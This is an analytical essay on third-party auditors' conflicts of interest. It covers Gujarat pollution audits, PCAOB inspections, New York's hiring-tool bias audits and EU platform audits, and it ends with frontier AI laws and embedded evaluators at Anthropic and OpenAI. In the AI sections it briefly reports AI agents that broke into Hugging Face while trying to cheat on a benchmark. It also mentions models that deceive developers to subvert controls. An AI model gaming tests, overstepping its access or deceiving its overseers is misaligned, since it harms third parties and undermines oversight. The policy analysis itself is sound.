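In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this conflict distorted pollution audits in India and tested a remedy. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

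### The market for pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up an audit scheme because government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

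To keep auditors honest, the scheme barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

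### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss her.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
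- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the probability, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between her reading and the college's recheck for each pollutant, putting these differences on a common scale and averaging them. An honest reading can differ from a recheck because a plant's emissions change from day to day. Such differences tend to cancel out over several pollutants and plants, but differences caused by systematic understatement do not.

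Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator.

### How much the auditors had been hiding

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Changes in emissions between visits cannot explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. For some very clean plants, auditors even reported higher emissions than the rechecks found, probably because inventing an inconspicuous number was cheaper than measuring.

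Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The paper's estimates imply the following shares of readings over the limit:

| | In the rechecks | In the auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 44.3% | 15.5% |
| New system | 38.5% | 33.1% |

Assuming auditors rarely invented violations, they reported about 35% of the real ones under the old system and 86% under the new one. These figures correspond to d × r in the deterrence condition, because auditors who never took a sample failed to detect violations rather than concealing them.

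Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The difference therefore wasn't simply a result of more honest people volunteering for the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

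### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the effect depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because these plants had a history of violations.

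The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. Almost all the improvement came from plants far above the limit. As in the inspection experiment, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore raised the expected penalty most for the worst polluters. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the new system might have made reports accurate without making the water cleaner.

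### Which part of the package worked

The lottery assigned all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee could not afford to take the samples.

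The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the system had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The bonus cannot have been the auditors' only motive. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making up the readings, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. A purely self-interested auditor would still have cheated unless she also feared losing future work or her licence. Rechecks made that fear realistic because the colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare their readings with hers.

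### From two cities to a national system

In January 2015 the regulator extended the reform to the whole state. The new rules introduced random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supported the study. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant.

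J-PAL and 3ie describe the adoption of the reform but give no results for pollution or false reporting under the statewide scheme. CAG, India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that only six had assessed the plant's air emission load (*Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, 2022). This sample is too small to describe the whole scheme, and an incomplete report need not be dishonest. But even an independent auditor cannot deter a violation she does not measure. The environmental information was also not public, so publicity could do little to penalize violations.

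The scheme also depends on the regulator's capacity. Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning* reports that a substantial loss of staff had weakened monitoring. In *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), the blogger gulzar05 had predicted such difficulties, arguing that audits with rechecks demand too much attention from a weak administration and that researchers should have tested a single layer of audits. Plants under the old system had a single layer, which produced mostly false reassurance. But those plants also chose their own auditors, so we don't know how well random assignment would work without rechecks.

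Whether auditors report what they find has become a more pressing question because India introduced national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from projects in which they have a financial or personal interest (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). In January 2026 the government also allowed registered private auditors to visit plants and verify compliance (Hindustan Times, *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*).

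Under the Environment Audit Rules, 2025, a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. Two law students writing in Law and Other Things (*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*) criticise this because it makes a private audit merely advisory. The provision could also discourage auditors from being lenient, but only if officials re-measure often enough to catch them. The students add that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports.

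### Who reports violations at factories

Auditors who inspect supplier factories for clothing brands and other buyers face a similar conflict. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

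The finding about payment fits the pattern in Gujarat, but here who paid was not assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways that statistical adjustments miss. The researchers also had no independent count of violations, so they could not tell directly whether an auditor had overlooked a problem or chosen not to report it. Experience and training probably help auditors notice more, while payment by the factory is more likely to affect what they choose to look for and report.

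The finding about repeat visits supports rotating auditors, but each new auditor must first learn how the organisation works. This may take a morning in a dye works but months in a bank. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings such as financial audits.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

American listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise these firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

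The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and otherwise at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support her opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. An engineering college in Gujarat could take a new sample of waste water, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly assess how well another professional did her job, and doing that job well is an adequacy duty.

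Such inspections seem to have made auditors stricter. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

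More warnings do not necessarily mean better audits, because an auditor who fears criticism can protect herself by warning about healthy companies too, which would raise the false-finding rate. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) provides some evidence against this. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm issued more negative opinions on such controls for clients whose accounts did contain errors. Neither study randomised inspections, so differences between countries or audit firms may explain part of the results.

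### Remedies that need something to measure

Random assignment, payment from a central pool and rotation can make an auditor more independent, whatever she is examining, because they reduce V, the business she would lose by reporting a violation. But an independent auditor may still do as little work as possible. Rechecks and pay for accuracy address that problem by raising q, the chance that someone exposes a false report. Both require a second examiner who can establish the right answer.

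Suppose a regulator rechecks audits to identify auditors who approve every firm without looking. If the rechecks find 30% of firms in violation, such an auditor agrees with them 70% of the time. If the duty concerns a stable physical quantity, an honest auditor might agree 98% of the time, and ten rechecks per auditor would usually reveal who is cheating. If the duty is to test a product well enough, two competent experts might agree only 80% of the time. In ten rechecks, an honest auditor would match the second expert about eight times and a cheating one about seven. The regulator would need roughly a hundred rechecks per auditor to tell them apart reliably, which is impractical in an industry with few firms. Paying auditors for accuracy would also reward them for guessing what the second expert is likely to think.

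A second examiner can still verify some of the facts behind a judgement about adequacy. She can repeat a named test and compare the scores, or check that working papers exist for an examination the auditor claims to have done. These checks would expose an auditor who invented evidence, but not one who honestly ran a test that was too easy and declared it sufficient. Sometimes a later event, such as an accident or a correction to a company's accounts, shows that the approval was wrong. By then the violation has done its damage, and the auditor can often argue that her judgement was reasonable at the time.

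## What mandated audits of hiring software and online platforms have shown

New York City has required outside audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires them for the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Neither government assigned audits at random, so we can't tell how many violations they prevented. But researchers have studied what the auditors examined, what they concluded and what happened to the companies afterwards.

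### Who decides whether a hiring tool needs an audit

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

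The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, so a violation that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500. The law's text doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation, so the maximum may be higher.

A tool is covered only if the employer relies entirely on its output, weighs that output more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that decides its recruiters give more weight to the interview therefore needs no audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

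In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents at 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

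The other 95% of these employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding the results. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. A missing disclosure proves a violation only if someone can establish that the company had to make it. Disclosure duties are normally the easiest kind to check, but Local Law 144 made this one almost impossible to check from outside.

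Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some employers had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A likely reason is that a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. As an invented example, suppose publishing a bad ratio makes a $2 million lawsuit 5 percentage points more likely, an expected cost of $100,000. Even if the city fined every offender it caught the full $547,500, an employer would save money on average by hiding the audit unless the city caught more than about 18% of offenders. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as we would expect if employers published mainly the favourable audits.

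Other employers avoided the duty by giving up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes the same reaction, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Giving up the tools protected applicants if the tools were biased, but it also meant no auditor found out whether they were.

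### What the published bias audits left out

By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to place an audit in the 53%.

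Checking only whether a report was on the employer's website would have missed other possible violations. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the legally required date when the employer began using the tool. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have skipped their yearly audit, or they may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed one.

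The numbers in the audits were often unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may use test data if there are too few real applicants, and some used scores from a random-number generator. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 on the least favourable assumption about applicants with missing data, and 28% might if those applicants came from the same mix of groups as the rest.

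These errors occurred even though the law specifies the formula. Auditors must divide each group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors of frontier AI models have a harder task, because no comparable formula exists for deciding whether a developer has tested a model well enough.

### Why the city found one problem and the state found 17

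In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody has confirmed that all 17 were violations, but the gap is too large to explain by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department also did not consistently consult that office when deciding whether the law covered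 a tool.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) points out that all 32 companies in the department's review had already published an audit. The review could therefore reveal faults in published audits, but not employers that had wrongly published nothing. To find those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. Applicants seldom know how an employer used its software, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department; in one case the caller was advised to complain to the employer.

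Sources disagree about whether the department had the power to do more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is unconvincing, because a department that waits for complaints it does not receive would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

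Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, and Timko and Schmidt report that such actions have been rare. The department may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department had also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, though over delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software.

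### What auditors concluded about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids uncertainty about coverage because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each very large platform by name. A law on frontier AI developers could do the same, since there are only a few of them. Under Article 37 of the DSA, each platform must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of the article in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If it is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports a count by KPMG, an accounting firm that itself audits platforms under the DSA:

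| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative opinions may reflect better compliance. But the percentages add up to 100% each year, so they apparently leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor declines to judge a duty that the platform failed the year before, the figures improve even if the platform has changed nothing.

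According to KPMG, content moderation received the most negative audit opinions in the second year. Platforms did particularly badly on handling users' complaints (Article 20), working with "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in reporting illegal content (Article 22), and acting against people who repeatedly misuse the service (Article 23). The systems for reporting illegal content (Article 16) were a recurring problem.

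Many of these are procedural duties that an auditor can test from outside by reporting a post and checking the response. The auditors seem to have done little such testing. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first-round reports and found no sign of large-scale testing. For one duty, the accounting firm EY described inspecting a submission to Facebook and confirming that an automatic receipt arrived. Under an earlier German law on online content, testers had sent platforms many notices and observed how they responded. Published figures were also hard to check. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices.

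### How platforms passed on systemic risk

Of the DSA's requirements, those in Articles 34 and 35 most resemble what frontier AI developers do under their safety frameworks. Platforms must identify the "systemic risks" of their services, such as risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, and take measures to reduce them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the opinions on these articles in all 19 first-round audits. Most were positive or positive with comments, and only X (formerly Twitter) received any negative ones.

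Platforms did well on the simple duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment. Auditors also passed most platforms on the much harder duties to assess and reduce risks, mainly because they checked whether a documented process existed, not whether its conclusions were right. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when this applies, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment. As with the hiring tools, the company could decide when the duty applied.

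Auditors also often took their standard of compliance from the platform. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. The DSA requires platforms to decide complaints "without undue delay", and the report on Facebook gives Meta's own definition of this, 72 hours. Holznagel argues that auditors should say what they think the law requires, even if they sometimes disagree. This would probably increase both detection and false findings, but an auditor who accepts a platform's definition can deter the platform only from breaking its own rule.

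Facebook and Instagram also had to let users choose a feed that does not depend on profiling. Campaigners pointed out that the choice did not persist, but EY did not mention this as a problem. Anyone with an account can discover such a fault, whereas outsiders usually cannot see how an AI developer tested a model before release. EY checked that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation code matched the public description, but it expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

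### Platforms under investigation

The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to judge the central duties on systemic risk because the Commission was already investigating them. EY left 14 provisions of the DSA out of its Facebook audit, and KPMG left six out of its TikTok audit. EY explained that the Commission might have contrary evidence that the auditor had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the 19 first-round audits, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

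Holznagel finds no exception in Article 37 that allows this. The harm to detection is limited, because the Commission is examining the same duties and has powers that an auditor lacks. But an investigation can take years, and in the meantime the public gets no independent opinion on the duties where the Commission has most reason to doubt compliance.

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, gave opinions on duties under investigation. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce that assessment. FTI therefore found violations of the duty to assess risks adequately largely because procedures and documents were missing, without having to decide how much risk a platform may accept.

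X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing among other things that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. For the second round it hired another auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. We can't be sure why X changed auditors, and some other EU laws require companies to do so periodically. Still, only two of the 19 companies switched after the first round, and an auditor who saw FTI lose this client would have reason to be more lenient.

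On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for violating transparency duties under the DSA. Albert notes that such decisions rest on the Commission's own legal findings, although audits can contribute to the factual background. FTI's report cannot have prompted the case, because the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared. When it imposed the fine, the Commission was still investigating X's systemic-risk duties, on which FTI had given negative opinions. The Commission also seems not to treat a positive opinion as final. According to KPMG, its requests for information to platforms concentrated on systemic-risk assessments, although auditors had approved most of those they judged.

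## What AI developers must do, and who audits them

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits begin in January 2028. As under the DSA, each company will choose its own auditor and publish the results. California, New York and the European Union impose similar safety duties on developers but don't require a general compliance audit. Some developers have voluntarily allowed outside evaluations.

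### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review expects this group to include only a handful of companies at present.

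The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous medical advice.

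From January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act prescribes the topics, but the developer decides how to address them. For example, it must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

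Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A separate yearly statement, due from January 2027, covers ownership and contact details.

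A developer must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act sets no special date for these duties, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. National Law Review, however, dates the duties to 2028.

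Few incidents would meet the definition. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. If such a break-in hurts nobody, the developer probably has to report it only under the fourth category, and the developer is the first to judge whether that category applies.

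### What the Illinois auditor examines

The yearly audit covers the section of the Act on the framework, the model reports and the summaries of internal use, which also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor has to check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but not whether it reported every incident within 72 hours.

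The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. She must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. She must disclose her methods, the kinds of information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they would make her work harder to recheck later, because she may have few working papers.

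Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The Act provides only for a redacted copy to be shared with the state, even on request. The law firm Hunton also describes the shared reports as redacted, though National Law Review writes that the state receives the full report. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit.

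### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and is in force. The RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, and takes effect in January 2027. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

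Neither state requires an audit, although advocates pushed for one, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the two laws, along with parts of the EU's AI Act, as requiring developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These tests are narrower than a compliance audit because they assess the model, not whether the company followed its safety procedures.

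Congress could still replace the state laws. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which National Law Review describes as a uniform national standard with independent audits. The bill's introduction does not displace any state law. Illinois's SB 315 does allow for a future federal law, by letting developers comply through federal rules that the state agency has designated as equivalent. Those rules must require audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own.

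### Duties that developers write for themselves

The table sorts the main duties into the four classes. The middle column describes the duties in Illinois, except where it names the EU. California and New York impose most of the same duties, apart from those connected with the audit.

| Class | Set by law or by the EU's Code | Set by the developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish the framework, model reports and redacted audit report; report incidents on time; send summaries of internal risks; file ownership details | Publish anything further it has promised |
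| Procedure duty | Review the framework and hire an auditor every year; keep unredacted documents; run an anonymous reporting channel for staff; in the EU, have outsiders test the riskiest models | Carry out the tests, release reviews and security steps it has named |
| Result duty | None | Stay within any measurable limit it has chosen, such as a maximum score on a test of weapons knowledge |
| Adequacy duty | In the EU, assess and reduce systemic risks | Make tests, safeguards and security good enough |

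Illinois provides for civil penalties against large developers for five violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about risk, failing to have an audit, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. Only the last concerns how a company tests a model, decides whether to release it and protects it from theft. All ten topics in the framework depend on that duty. So nearly everything Illinois requires a developer to do to reduce a danger, rather than describe it, is something the developer itself has promised to do.

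A single document can serve several jurisdictions. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and also designed it to meet the EU's Code of Practice.

A developer that writes its own framework can choose which class its duties fall into. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours testing each model before release. That is a procedure duty, which an auditor can check by asking for the biologists' invoices. If a rival promises "appropriate expert testing", it has an adequacy duty, which it would probably violate only by doing almost nothing. The first company might be in violation after 150 hours of testing, while the second passes after 20. A company can also weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Platform auditors were in a similar position when they accepted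 Meta's own definition of "undue delay".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

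The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

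### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". This practice, known as embedded assessment, had begun in a limited form by December.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

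Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but may publish without the company's approval. In the bottom tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results. A company that says it "works with independent evaluators" could mean any of these arrangements.

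OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. None of these assignments is a general check on whether OpenAI follows its framework.

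Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

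The critics are right that the programme falls short of the pledge, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. But OpenAI is giving outsiders access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which they would not get by testing a finished product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that Altman has not kept his promise.

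### Who controls the published report

In all three arrangements below, the developer chose or will choose its auditor. The arrangements differ in what the auditor can see and what the developer can remove from the auditor's report.

| | Illinois audit from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff |
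| What the developer may remove or ask to remove | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Auditor's right to comment publicly on removals | Not mentioned in the Act | Yes | Yes |

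The voluntary arrangements protect the evaluator more here than the Illinois statute does. The statute requires a developer to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and the state receives the same redacted version, so officials may be unable to tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or evidence of a violation. A finding that the developer removes does not meet the deterrence condition, because it has not reached anyone who can punish the developer.

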